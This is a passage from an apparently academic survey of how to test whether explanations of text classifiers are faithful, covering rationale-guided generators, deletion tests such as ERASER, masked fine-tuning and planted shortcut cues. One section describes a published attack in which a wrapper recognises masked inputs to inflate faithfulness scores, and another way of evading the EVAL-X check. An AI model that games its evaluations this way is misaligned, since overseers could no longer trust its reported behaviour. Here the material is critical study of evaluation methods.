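Feldhus and colleagues also trained another language model, T5, to reproduce BERT's label from the explanation alone. It succeeded on 94.26 per cent of reviews with templates and 81.25 per cent with GPT-3.5's explanations, and on 91.94 and 69.16 per cent of news articles. I don't put much weight on this comparison, because T5 was probably given GPT-3.5's explanations only for the texts in the human study, which Feldhus and colleagues had chosen to include many BERT errors. GPT-3.5's figures correspond to 65 of 80 reviews and 83 of 120 articles, while the template figures don't fit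 those totals. The misread scores are better evidence that GPT-3.5 was unfaithful to its input.

### Detecting an added reason

Suppose a generator receives our review, the label "positive" and the rationale "acting is superb". It writes:

> The reviewer calls the acting superb, and the word "but" shows that this matters more than the plot.

This is a sensible reading of the review, but the rationale doesn't include "but" or anything about the plot. The generator added the second reason itself.

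To detect this, we can list the words that the explanation uses as evidence ("acting", "superb", "but" and "plot") and look for them in the review. All four are there, so this check finds nothing wrong, although it would catch an invented reason such as "the moving soundtrack". We then check whether the words are in the rationale. "But" and "plot" are not, so half of the cited words have no support in the rationale.

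Coverage would not reveal the problem. Using the scores from the table in the first section, "acting" and "superb" have a coverage of 0.53, and adding "but" and "plot" raises it to 0.73. A generator can increase its coverage by citing more words, so we also need to measure what share of the cited words belongs to the rationale.

Word matching fails when the generator paraphrases. For example, the explanation "The reviewer left the cinema happy" cites no particular word from the review, so a person or a second language model has to judge whether the rationale supports it.

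We can also test the added reason on the classifier by changing "but" to "and". If the probability of "positive" stays at 0.90, there is no sign that the classifier relied on "but". If it falls to 0.70, "but" mattered, and the generator guessed something that the rationale missed. The rationale doesn't support the reason in either case, but the reason seems false only in the first.

Finally, we can give the generator a wrong rationale, "plot is thin", with the same review and label. If it still writes about the superb acting, it is ignoring the rationale. This test is useful for the methods below because it works even when the rationale doesn't enter the generator as words.

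### G-TEx: highlighted words as a graph

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, built the rationale into the generator's architecture. (PLMR, in the previous section, comes from a different Yuan.) Their system, G-TEx, uses T5 or BART, two models that combine an encoder for reading with a decoder for writing. It works as follows:

1. One copy of the model learns to predict labels only.
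2. G-TEx takes the attention head in this copy's last decoder layer that matters most for the label, and scores each input token by the average attention it receives.
3. It builds a graph with one node per token and connects the highest-scoring tokens to one another.
4. A second copy, with an extra graph layer three quarters of the way through its encoder, learns to write the label followed by an explanation. Its training examples contain explanations that people wrote.

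In the main version, the graph layer updates the hidden state $h_v$ of token $v$ by combining it with the average hidden state of the tokens connected to it, $N(v)$:

$$h'_v=\sigma\Big(W\big[h_v\,;\,\operatorname{mean}_{u\in N(v)}h_u\big]\Big)$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is an activation function, and the semicolon means the two vectors are joined end to end. If G-TEx had selected "acting" and "superb" in our review, each would receive information from the other, while "thin" would have no neighbours. The result passes through the remaining encoder layers to the decoder. Two variants connect pairs of tokens or pairs of spans from different parts of the input, such as the two sentences in an inference task.

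The system takes a text and a graph as input and outputs a label and an explanation. The explanation may not match the highlights, because the highlights come from the first copy of the model while the explanation accompanies the second copy's label. The two copies may use different words or even predict different labels. The decoder can also still use every token, so it doesn't have to write about the highlighted ones.

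To test the explanations, Yuan and colleagues inserted random adjectives before nouns. If an adjective changed the label, a faithful explanation should mention it. This table gives the share of all texts in which the label changed but the explanation omitted the adjective (lower is better). e-SNLI is about inference between two sentences, and ComVE asks which of two statements contradicts common sense:

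| How the highlighted tokens enter | T5, e-SNLI | T5, ComVE | BART, e-SNLI | BART, ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 17.7% | 69.0% | 22.5% | 70.5% |
| As a list in the prompt | 14.7% | 68.9% | 24.5% | 68.8% |
| As a graph | 11.1% | 57.5% | 14.8% | 58.3% |

The largest improvement over a model without highlights was 12.18 percentage points, for BART on ComVE. Putting the same tokens in the prompt helped much less, so how the rationale enters the generator matters.

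However, a system can improve on this measure by changing its labels less often, without explaining them any better. When BART's label on ComVE changed, the explanation omitted the adjective 91.1 per cent of the time without highlights and 87.9 per cent with the graph. Comparing these figures with the table implies that the label changed in about 77 per cent of texts without highlights and 66 per cent with the graph. Most of the 12-point improvement therefore comes from more stable labels. The result for T5 on e-SNLI is more convincing, since the omission rate when the label changed fell from 47.7 to 33.8 per cent.

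The choice of connections also matters. On ComVE, connecting pairs of tokens instead of the highest-scoring single tokens gave T5 a score of 76.9 per cent, worse than using no highlights.

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the G-TEx work, reports a more basic objection to such tests. They may show only that a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not that the same internal computation produced both the label and the explanation. For example, a generator might mention an inserted adjective because it is conspicuous. The thesis also describes CLUE, a related method for fact-checking, which uses pairs of spans to steer a model towards explaining its uncertainty in terms of agreements and conflicts in the evidence. CLUE steers the model during generation, so no fine-tuning is needed.

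### Passing vectors to the generator

The third method passes the rationale to the generator as a vector. X-Troll, which Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Troll*, developed, detects social-media accounts that states run to manipulate public debate. A selector marks important tokens in an account's posts. A small adapter network then converts the rationale's vector $r$ into a vector that fits among the language model's own token vectors:

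$$E(r)=W_2\max(0,\,W_1r+b_1)+b_2$$

The language model receives this vector between two marker tokens and writes a summary of why the account looks suspicious.

A vector can include context that a list of words loses, such as whether a post uses "gangs" literally or as an insult. But X-Troll's classifier pools the hidden states of the selected tokens, which may already contain information from the rest of the timeline. If $r$ comes from the same hidden states, the summary can draw on posts outside the rationale, and nobody can check this by reading $r$. The language model might also ignore $r$ and write a typical description of a troll.

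Tian and colleagues evaluated the summaries with G-Eval, in which a language model rates them from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They tried four language models on three influence campaigns. Adding the rationale selector raised the average score in ten of the twelve combinations of model and campaign and lowered it in the other two. The largest relative gain was from 2.609 to 2.796, and the largest loss was from 2.904 to 2.774. None of the four criteria measures whether the classifier used the reasons in the summary. The summaries also scored almost as well without the selector, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the generator used the rationale.

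*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) compares a loose and a close connection between a classifier and a generator. The data came from four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained why. The classifier predicts the labels a particular annotator would choose, and the generator writes that annotator's explanation.

In the looser version, the generator receives a text prompt that includes the classifier's probabilities for the three labels. These probabilities indicate the classifier's confidence but not its reasons, so the generator has to find a reason in the text. The closer version also passes on the classifier's internal vector, which combines the text with the annotator's identity and background. A two-layer network turns this vector into a series of vectors that go before the prompt. Training adjusts this network and the generator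 but leaves the classifier unchanged.

The closer version's explanations were slightly more similar in meaning to the annotators' own (53.4 against 51.0 out of 100) but shared slightly less wording with them (24.0 against 24.5). The test set had only 50 items, so these differences may not be meaningful. Sarumi and colleagues discuss this similarity under the heading of faithfulness, but I have been using "plausibility" for agreement with human explanations.

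They also report label F1 scores of 92.3 for the looser version and 93.9 for the closer one, compared with 70.5 for an earlier classifier without explanations. They credit the improvement to modelling explanations, which is puzzling because training the generator doesn't change the classifier in either version.

One example shows how little the probabilities constrain the generator. The looser version's output attributed a rise in productivity to investment in information technology, "not the financial sector", and included the sentence "The model probabilities are (0.25, 0.22, 0.55)". If these numbers follow the order in the prompt, the classifier gave "neutral" the highest probability, but the explanation reads like a reason for "contradiction".

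### Extracting evidence before the prediction

*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) gives a language model the rationale before the model makes a prediction. The aim is to identify suspected overdoses from investigators' reports, which are available months before the cause of death is confirmed.

The encoder Clinical-ModernBERT first extracts sentences that show features on an expert list, such as injection equipment at the scene. No one had marked such sentences in the 9,263 reports, so three larger language models labelled the sentences by majority vote, and the encoder learned from those labels. A fine-tuned language model then predicts whether the death was an overdose. The explanation consists of the extracted sentences, so no generator can alter or add to them.

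This table gives macro-F1, which counts both outcomes equally:

| Input to the predictor | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Extracted sentences | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Full report and extracted sentences | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| Full report and a standard statement for each feature | 0.812 | 0.776 |

The best result was 0.831, against 0.721 for an existing rule-based system that needs experts to enter the features by hand. The extracted sentences add no new information, since they are already in the report, but they evidently help the predictor find what matters. The standard statements, such as one that there was injection equipment at the scene, helped less. A simple classifier given only which features are present reached 0.621, so that information alone is not enough to match the best result.

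The most accurate version has the weakest link between evidence and prediction. Because it receives the full report, it may rely on a sentence that the encoder did not extract. An expert can correct the extracted evidence before the prediction, but a sentence deleted from the list remains in the report, so the system can still use it. Predicting from only the extracted sentences, as the select-then-predict classifiers of the previous section do, solves both problems but lowers macro-F1 by 0.05 to 0.07 compared with the most accurate version.

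### Which explanations help to predict a model?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared the simulatability of verbalized importance scores and explanations that models wrote about their own answers. It studied question answering, not classification. A model answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and a judge then predicted its answer to another question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The judge was a language model, GPT-5-mini, so the results may not hold for human readers.

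This table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of 1,204 answers that the judge predicted exactly:

| Explanation of the original answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important words, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Both, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Important parts, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
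| Model's own explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's own step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Individual words were nearly useless, and adding them to the most important sentence made that sentence less helpful. Rewriting the evidence fluently added little. GPT-4o-mini had to express the selected evidence in one concise sentence, which may have removed details the judge needed. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, step-by-step reasoning and whole sentences again performed best for Llama, and the rewriting helped even less.

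These results may not apply to text classifiers. In question answering, an influential sentence can contain facts relevant to the next question. Our review has only one sentence, so selecting the most important sentence would return the entire text.

Step-by-step reasoning helped most. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama, probably because the reasoning helped the judge understand the passage.

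## Testing rationales by deleting words

Deletion tests measure how a classifier responds when words are deleted from its input, whereas a judge who reads an explanation can only say whether it helps to predict the classifier's output. Many of the comparisons in earlier sections depend on these tests.

### The ERASER protocol

In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues score a ranking of the tokens by averaging the results for its top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. If $r_k$ contains the tokens up to the $k$-th of these levels, and $B$ is the set of levels, then the comprehensiveness of the ranking is

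$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\Big(p(x)-p(x\setminus r_k)\Big)$$

The sum has six terms, because $k=0$ stands for deleting nothing. Suppose the probability of "positive" for a 100-token review falls by 0.04, 0.15, 0.28, 0.42 and 0.61 at the five levels. These drops add up to 1.50, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.25. Sufficiency is calculated the same way, but using the drop in probability when the model is given only $r_k$.

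Because of the averaging, the order in which a method ranks words affects its result. Two methods that choose the same 20 tokens get the same result at the 20 per cent level, but the one that ranks "superb" first gets a larger fall at 1 per cent. The averages are coarse for short texts. One of ERASER's datasets, e-SNLI, averages 16 tokens per text, so 1 and 5 per cent are both less than one token.

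DeYoung and colleagues intend a high comprehensiveness to show that the rationale includes everything the classifier needed, and a low sufficiency to show that it includes enough for the same prediction. But the numbers depend on the classifier, so they also report the scores of random rankings, averaged over ten runs. This table gives comprehensiveness followed by sufficiency for a BERT classifier with an LSTM and an attention layer on top:

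| Ranking | Film reviews | Fact-checking (FEVER) | Inference (e-SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

Random rankings match attention's sufficiency of 0.122 on FEVER and beat it on e-SNLI. LIME is best throughout, which is unsurprising because it also works by removing words and measuring the classifier's response.

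The benchmark applies these measures only to importance scores. DeYoung and colleagues treat classifiers that see only the selected words as faithful by construction, so they test only how well the selected words match people's choices and don't check for the label leakage described earlier. They also say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question, and they call their leaderboard a "results board" that doesn't privilege any one measure. Palikhe and colleagues nevertheless describe the two measures as widely adopted.

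Later papers calculate these scores differently, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. Sun counts how often the label changes instead of measuring the probability, and averages over every possible length. To compare single words with pairs of words or spans, she also gives each type of explanation the same number of tokens. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) divides comprehensiveness by the fall in probability from deleting the whole text. If deleting everything lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.50, and deleting the rationale lowers it to 0.60, the normalized score is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. DecompX and ALTI performed best in that study, consistent with their developers' results.

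### Texts unlike the training data

Deleting "superb" from our review leaves "The plot is thin, but the acting is". If the probability of "positive" then falls from 0.90 to 0.35, the classifier may have lost its main evidence, or it may be unreliable on incomplete sentences, which were rare in its training data. A deletion test cannot distinguish these causes.

Random rankings are only a partial control. Deleting random words also breaks sentences, but it damages a text differently from deleting every adjective. Replacing words with BERT's mask token instead of deleting them doesn't solve the problem either. BERT was pretrained on texts with about 15 per cent of the tokens hidden, while ERASER removes up to half. Ordinary fine-tuning may also erode what the encoder learned about the mask token in pretraining.

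Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose removing part of each token's vector instead of the whole token. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025), which uses this method alongside the ordinary one, gives the formula

$$x'_i=x_i\odot e_i,\qquad e_{i,k}\sim\operatorname{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

where $e_i$ is a random string of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors position by position. For soft sufficiency, $q_i$ is the token's importance score, between 0 and 1. For soft comprehensiveness, it is one minus that score. If "superb" has a score of 0.75, soft sufficiency keeps about 576 of the 768 numbers in its vector, and soft comprehensiveness keeps about 192.

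Soft masking also removes the need to choose a cutoff. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, reports both ordinary and soft measures because the ordinary ones require a yes-or-no decision for every token, while the soft ones can use the scores directly.

Zhao and Aletras report that the soft measures consistently favor more faithful explanations than the hard measures do. Testing this claim requires knowing which explanations are more faithful, and ordinary datasets don't include that information. The soft inputs keep the sentence's length and word order, but they are probably still unfamiliar to the classifier, since no word in BERT's vocabulary has a vector with a random quarter of its numbers set to zero.

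### Making masked texts familiar

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, change the classifier instead of the test. Their procedure has three parts:

1. **Masked fine-tuning.** Half of the texts in each training batch stay intact. For each of the others, the program draws a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and masks that share of the tokens at random. The classifier learns to predict the label in both cases.
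2. **A check for unfamiliar inputs.** A statistical test called MaSF records how the classifier's internal values are distributed on separate texts that have been masked at random in the same way. It then calculates how unusual the values are for the test texts, after an importance method has chosen what to mask.
3. **The deletion test.** The program masks the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top 10 per cent, calculates new importance scores for the masked text, and masks another 10 per cent. It continues until nothing is left and compares the classifier's performance at each step with its performance under random masking.

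The second part is necessary because masking by importance is not random. A method that always masks adjectives, for example, could produce texts that random masking rarely produces. Because the test's null hypothesis is that the texts are familiar, it can show that they are unfamiliar but cannot prove that they are familiar.

The third part recalculates the scores because one of two redundant words, such as "superb" and "brilliant", may seem unnecessary until the other is deleted.

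Madsen and colleagues tested masked fine-tuning on RoBERTa classifiers for 16 datasets, with five random starting points each. It did not lower performance on intact texts, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to train on two artificial reasoning tasks.

With every token masked, a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common label. Classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, which is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs are a problem. Classifiers with masked fine-tuning reached the expected level. They also passed the MaSF check in almost all cases, while ordinary classifiers passed it inconsistently. An ordinary classifier did pass on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, perhaps because the training set was too small to undo what RoBERTa had learned about the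 mask token. Classifiers with masked fine-tuning failed the check on a few datasets when every token was masked. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to MaSF, which had very few completely masked texts to learn from.

This table gives the area between the performance curve for random masking and the curve for each method, in per cent. A higher number means that the method's choices damaged performance more than random ones, and a negative number means that they damaged it less. bAbI-2 is one of the artificial tasks:

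| Importance score | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, with signs | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Gradient × input, without signs | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients, with signs | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, without signs | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out, with signs | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Leave-one-out, without signs | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

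Keeping the signs of the word scores greatly improves the results of integrated gradients and leave-one-out, as it did for DecompX, because masking only the supporting words can push the classifier towards the wrong label. Gradient times input does worse with signs than without them on both datasets, and worse than chance on SST-2. This supports the suspicion, raised by Brinner and Zarrieß's results on film reviews, that its signs are unreliable.

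Leave-one-out clearly beats integrated gradients on SST-2 here, though other papers often treat it as too crude. Madsen and colleagues explain that leave-one-out measures the effect of masking, which is meaningful only if the classifier can handle masks. The search in the last row optimizes the test itself, so its success is weak evidence that it would do well by another standard.

Masked fine-tuning addresses the objection about strange inputs better than soft masking does, because it includes a check. It also improves on an older method, ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the supposedly important words and then trains a new classifier. Madsen and colleagues object that ROAR requires a lot of computation, leaks the correct label and evaluates a different classifier from the one in use. Masked fine-tuning needs only one round of training, and the classifier it tests can be the one deployed.

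Masked fine-tuning cannot be used to test an existing classifier that must stay unchanged. A more basic limitation is that the classifier may handle a masked text differently from the original, even when such texts are familiar. Suppose a classifier relies on "superb" in the full review, but masked fine-tuning has taught it to fall back on "acting" when no adjective is visible. Once "superb" is gone, the test would find "acting" important, although it made no difference in the full review. Recalculating the scores at every step adds to this problem, since the later scores explain the masked texts and not the original.

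### Raising the scores without better rationales

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a classifier can get excellent deletion scores without any change to its predictions or rationales on ordinary texts. They exploited the fact behind the previous objection, that a text with words missing is easy to recognize.

They trained a second BERT model, the case detector, to tell whether an input was an original text, a rationale on its own, or a text without its rationale. In the last two cases, it also had to recognize the label that the rationale was for. With two labels, that makes five cases. A wrapper around the original classifier then works as follows:

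- If the input is an original text, the wrapper passes it to the classifier and returns the usual prediction.
- If the input is a rationale for "positive", it gives "positive" a probability of 1.
- If the input is a text without its rationale for "positive", it gives "positive" a probability of 0.

In our review, "superb" alone would get a probability of 1 and the remaining words a probability of 0, whatever the classifier had relied on. The rationales in the experiment contained the top 10 per cent of the words. This table shows comprehensiveness before and after adding the wrapper:

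| Source of the rationale | Film reviews | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.03 → 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.01 → 0.65 |

Random words score higher with the wrapper than any real method does without it. The BoolQ results are perhaps the most striking, because the classifier could hardly answer the questions, with an F1 of only 58.4.

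Sufficiency improved less, by an average of 0.05 on the film reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ. The original film classifier was already confident when it saw only the rationale, so there was little room to improve. There is also a limit on the two measures together. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency (which should be low) is

$$\big(p(x)-p(x\setminus r)\big)-\big(p(x)-p(r)\big)=p(r)-p(x\setminus r)$$

and this cannot exceed 1. The wrapper raised the average from 0.14 to 0.78 on the film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ. For LIME on BoolQ, it reached 1.00.

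Training losses like those of UNIREX and RTP could reward a milder version of the same trick, even if nobody would build such a wrapper in earnest. Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark is useful only if efforts to improve the score bring real progress, and these measures fail that requirement.

The wrapper in their attack replaces the classifier's behaviour on incomplete texts. The measures can still be informative for comparing several importance methods on one fixed classifier, if nobody trained it with the test in mind, but comparing scores between classifiers is much riskier.

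Hsia and colleagues also attacked EVAL-X, an evaluation designed to catch coded rationales, such as a full stop that stands for "positive". In EVAL-X, a separate evaluator, trained on randomly masked texts, predicts the label from the rationale. The evaluator hasn't learned the code, so its accuracy should fall sharply if the rationale is just a full stop.

To get around this, they first obtained the classifier's label and then selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. The rationales used nothing else from the classifier. With ten words per film review, the evaluator was 83.7 per cent accurate, compared with 92.5 per cent for the classifier, which was within the 10 per cent drop that Hsia and colleagues allowed before counting a rationale as coded. With 100 words, the evaluator reached 92.4 per cent. So although training an evaluator on masked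 texts makes its inputs resemble its training data, it doesn't ensure that the rationale has anything to do with how the classifier reached its label.

### What sufficiency measures

Sufficiency is a difference between two probabilities, so a rationale can score well without being strong evidence. If a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.52 on a full review and 0.50 on the rationale alone, the sufficiency is 0.02. That is better than the 0.06 for "superb" in our example, even though a probability of 0.50 favors neither class.

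In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (November 2025), Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens examined this problem with human rationales. They renamed the measure "contextual impact" because it shows how much the words outside the rationale raise or lower the predicted probability. A value near zero means those words make little or no net difference, and a negative value means they lower the probability.

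They fine-tuned four small models (BERT, ModernBERT, and the text generators Pythia and GPT-Neo) on six datasets, three times per task. The tasks included sentiment, hate speech, inference between sentences and finding names in a text. For each text, they calculated the sufficiency of the human rationale. They then tested whether good sufficiency went with two other signs of an informative rationale:

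- **Can a model learn to find the words?** They trained a token classifier to recognize the rationale and compared its F1 with that of always choosing the more common token label.
- **Do the words help to train a classifier?** They added a loss that pushed the attention weights towards the rationale and measured the change in F1.

If low sufficiency values identify informative rationales, models should find the rationale words more accurately and benefit more from them in training on datasets with low values. Sufficiency did not correlate with how well models found the words. Its correlation with the training benefit was −0.49 for BERT, which is in the expected direction but far from significant with only six datasets ($p=0.33$). The other models showed little or no correlation between sufficiency and the training benefit.

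The results for individual texts went the other way. Kamp and colleagues compared the tenth of the texts with the highest values, where the rationale was supposedly least sufficient, with the tenth with the lowest. On the task where the attention loss helped BERT most, the resulting classifier was right 62 percentage points more often on the high-value texts. On the task where the loss helped least, the gap was 15 points. The corresponding gaps were 75 and 38 points for GPT-Neo, 9 and 4 for Pythia, and 1 and −7 for ModernBERT.

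Kamp and colleagues infer that sufficiency captures how a rationale interacts with its context, not how informative it is by itself. The direction of the gaps is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they calculated sufficiency with the probability of the correct label, whereas DeYoung and colleagues use that of the predicted label. A value of 0.6 is possible only if the full text gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.6, so the classifier must be right. A value of −0.6 is possible only if that probability is 0.4 or lower, so with two labels the classifier must be wrong. Texts with very high values would therefore have more correct predictions than texts with very low values, whatever the rationales were like. This applies directly to the classifier that produced the values, but the one trained with the attention loss probably makes many of the same predictions.

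Other results support their interpretation without this difficulty. BERT had positive average values across the tasks, while ModernBERT's were negative overall, even though both models received the same human rationales. The measure evidently depends on how a particular model reacts to isolated words. Kamp and colleagues got similar results whether they removed the context or masked it, so the gap between models is not due to one deletion method.

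On HateXplain, they also compared rationales containing every word that at least one annotator marked with those containing only words that all annotators marked. The longer rationales had lower values for all four models. Again, this doesn't necessarily mean that the disputed words were important, since a longer rationale leaves less context to make a difference.

### How much of the text remains

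ERASER compares methods at the same rationale lengths, but soft masking doesn't. A method that gives high scores to most words keeps most of the text in the soft sufficiency test, and the prediction then changes less. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured how much this matters for Llama 3.1 8B, a text generator, on film reviews. Their version of the test keeps or erases each token's whole vector at random, with the importance score as the probability of keeping it. They adjust sufficiency so that higher is better:

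| Method | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Size of the gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, beats random scores. Both keep about three or more times as many words as any of the others.

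Their solution is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each text and method so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a method gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, an average of 0.29. With $\alpha=0.5$, they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 0.45. The order stays the same, but now the test keeps 45 per cent of the words on average. Another method whose scores already average 0.45 would keep $\alpha=1$, and the two would be comparable. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

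With this control, random scores fell to last place for sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, on both Llama and a second text generator, Mistral. For comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight real methods on one generator, and on the other they beat two and tied with a third. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan say this could mean that the models need a lot of context, or that the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

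The exact results may not apply to encoders, but the flaw Huang and Chan correct affects any soft measure that uses raw importance scores as probabilities, whatever the model, including soft scores for BERT. As they acknowledge, the correction doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because erased vectors still don't look like ordinary text.

They also run a version of the test that keeps the attention weights from the original text. Normally, erasing "superb" removes its content and also changes the other tokens' attention weights. With the weights fixed, erasing it mainly removes its content. A method like DecompX, which also treats attention weights as fixed, would be closer to this version of the test.

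### A strong hidden state with weak rationales

*Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, August 2026) shows what a deletion test can reveal when a classifier's internal vectors look excellent. The study compared three BERT classifiers that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. One, DAPF, adds a sentence about the patient's diagnosis to the transcript, with a mask token in place of the diagnosis. BERT fills in the mask, and words such as "dementia" or "healthy" determine the label. The other two predict from the [CLS] vector in the usual way, and one of them also receives DAPF's added sentence.

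DAPF was slightly more accurate, at 82.9 per cent against 80.8 per cent for each of the others. To measure how much information about the diagnosis its vectors contained, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the frozen hidden states from the last layer. The probe's macro-F1 was 0.799 with DAPF's hidden state at the mask token, and 0.770 and 0.768 with the [CLS] vectors of the other two. When they shuffled the diagnoses, the score for DAPF's vector dropped to 0.470, so the probe had not simply found patterns in noise.

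They then used integrated gradients to find the words that supported a prediction of dementia. The deletion test masks the highest-ranked of these words, and the probability of dementia should fall. The insertion test starts with the words masked and restores them, and the probability should recover. Positive numbers in this table are changes in the expected direction:

| Classifier | Test | Top 5% | Top 20% | Top 50% |
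|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPF | Deletion | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 |
| DAPF | Insertion | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| [CLS] | Deletion | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| [CLS] | Insertion | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| [CLS] with added sentence | Deletion | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| [CLS] with added sentence | Insertion | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.123 |

Restoring the words that supposedly supported a dementia prediction made DAPF less likely to predict dementia. DAPF, the classifier with the most informative final hidden state, therefore had the least faithful word scores by this test. The added sentence alone doesn't explain the difference, because the third classifier also received it and behaved like the second.

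The highest-scoring words for DAPF included "reach", "cookies", "something" and "well". Some of these describe the picture, which shows children stealing cookies, and others are ordinary conversational words. None is an obvious sign of dementia. They could still be a faithful rationale if the classifier used them, but the insertion results provide no evidence that it did.

A probe shows that a vector contains information about the diagnosis, but not which words that information came from. DAPF might combine many weak signals from the whole transcript, in which case no short list of words would be a good rationale. Integrated gradients might also work badly for this classifier. Finally, the mask token might have a special role in DAPF, as the place where the diagnosis goes, so that extra masks in the transcript disturb DAPF more than they disturb the other two. The experiment cannot separate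 these explanations.

The study is also small, with 48 test transcripts and five random starting points. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde warn that masking half of a transcript may reflect the model's sensitivity to strange inputs as well as the importance of the words. This objection applies less to the negative insertion scores at 5 and 20 per cent, but those scores are also closer to zero.

### Reading a deletion score

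Suppose deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.55, and deleting another word from the review lowers it by 0.05 on average (the second figure is invented). Then this classifier's output depends much more on "superb" than on a typical word, given this way of deleting words. If another importance method chooses "plot", and deleting it lowers the probability by 0.02, that method's one-word rationale is worse by the same test. Both conclusions compare deletions of the same size on one classifier. They are stronger if the classifier has learned to handle missing words and hasn't been trained to score well on this test.

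A low score is harder to interpret, because deleting one of two redundant words may change nothing even though the classifier used both. A high score doesn't show how the word affected the classifier. The classifier may have treated "superb" as praise, or its output may have changed because the sentence was missing an adjective. To test whether a method finds the words a classifier relies on, researchers need texts where they already know which words those are.

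## Testing rationales against planted cues, and checking their stability

To know which words a classifier relies on, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, insert artificial tokens that determine the label into the training data, then check whether importance scores find them. They had in mind a developer who suspects that a classifier has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on its training data but not elsewhere. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews learn to ignore most of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Sarpong and Commey value the protocol because, unlike a human rationale, it establishes what the model relied on.

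### The protocol

Call the two artificial tokens A and B. The protocol has six steps:

1. **Choose a type of cue.** In the simplest type, A means "negative" and B means "positive".
2. **Make the data.** A program copies texts from a real dataset, inserts the cue at a random place and sets the label accordingly, whatever the text says. Our review might become "The plot is thin, A but the acting is superb", with the label "negative". These copies enlarge the dataset by 20 per cent. A separate test set consists entirely of texts with cues.
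3. **Train two classifiers of the same design**, one on the mixed data and one on the original data. They should do about equally well on ordinary texts.
4. **Verify the cue.** On the test set with cues, the first classifier should be right nearly every time and the second about half the time.
5. **Score the tokens** of these texts with every importance method.
6. **Compare** each method's highest-scoring tokens with the cue.

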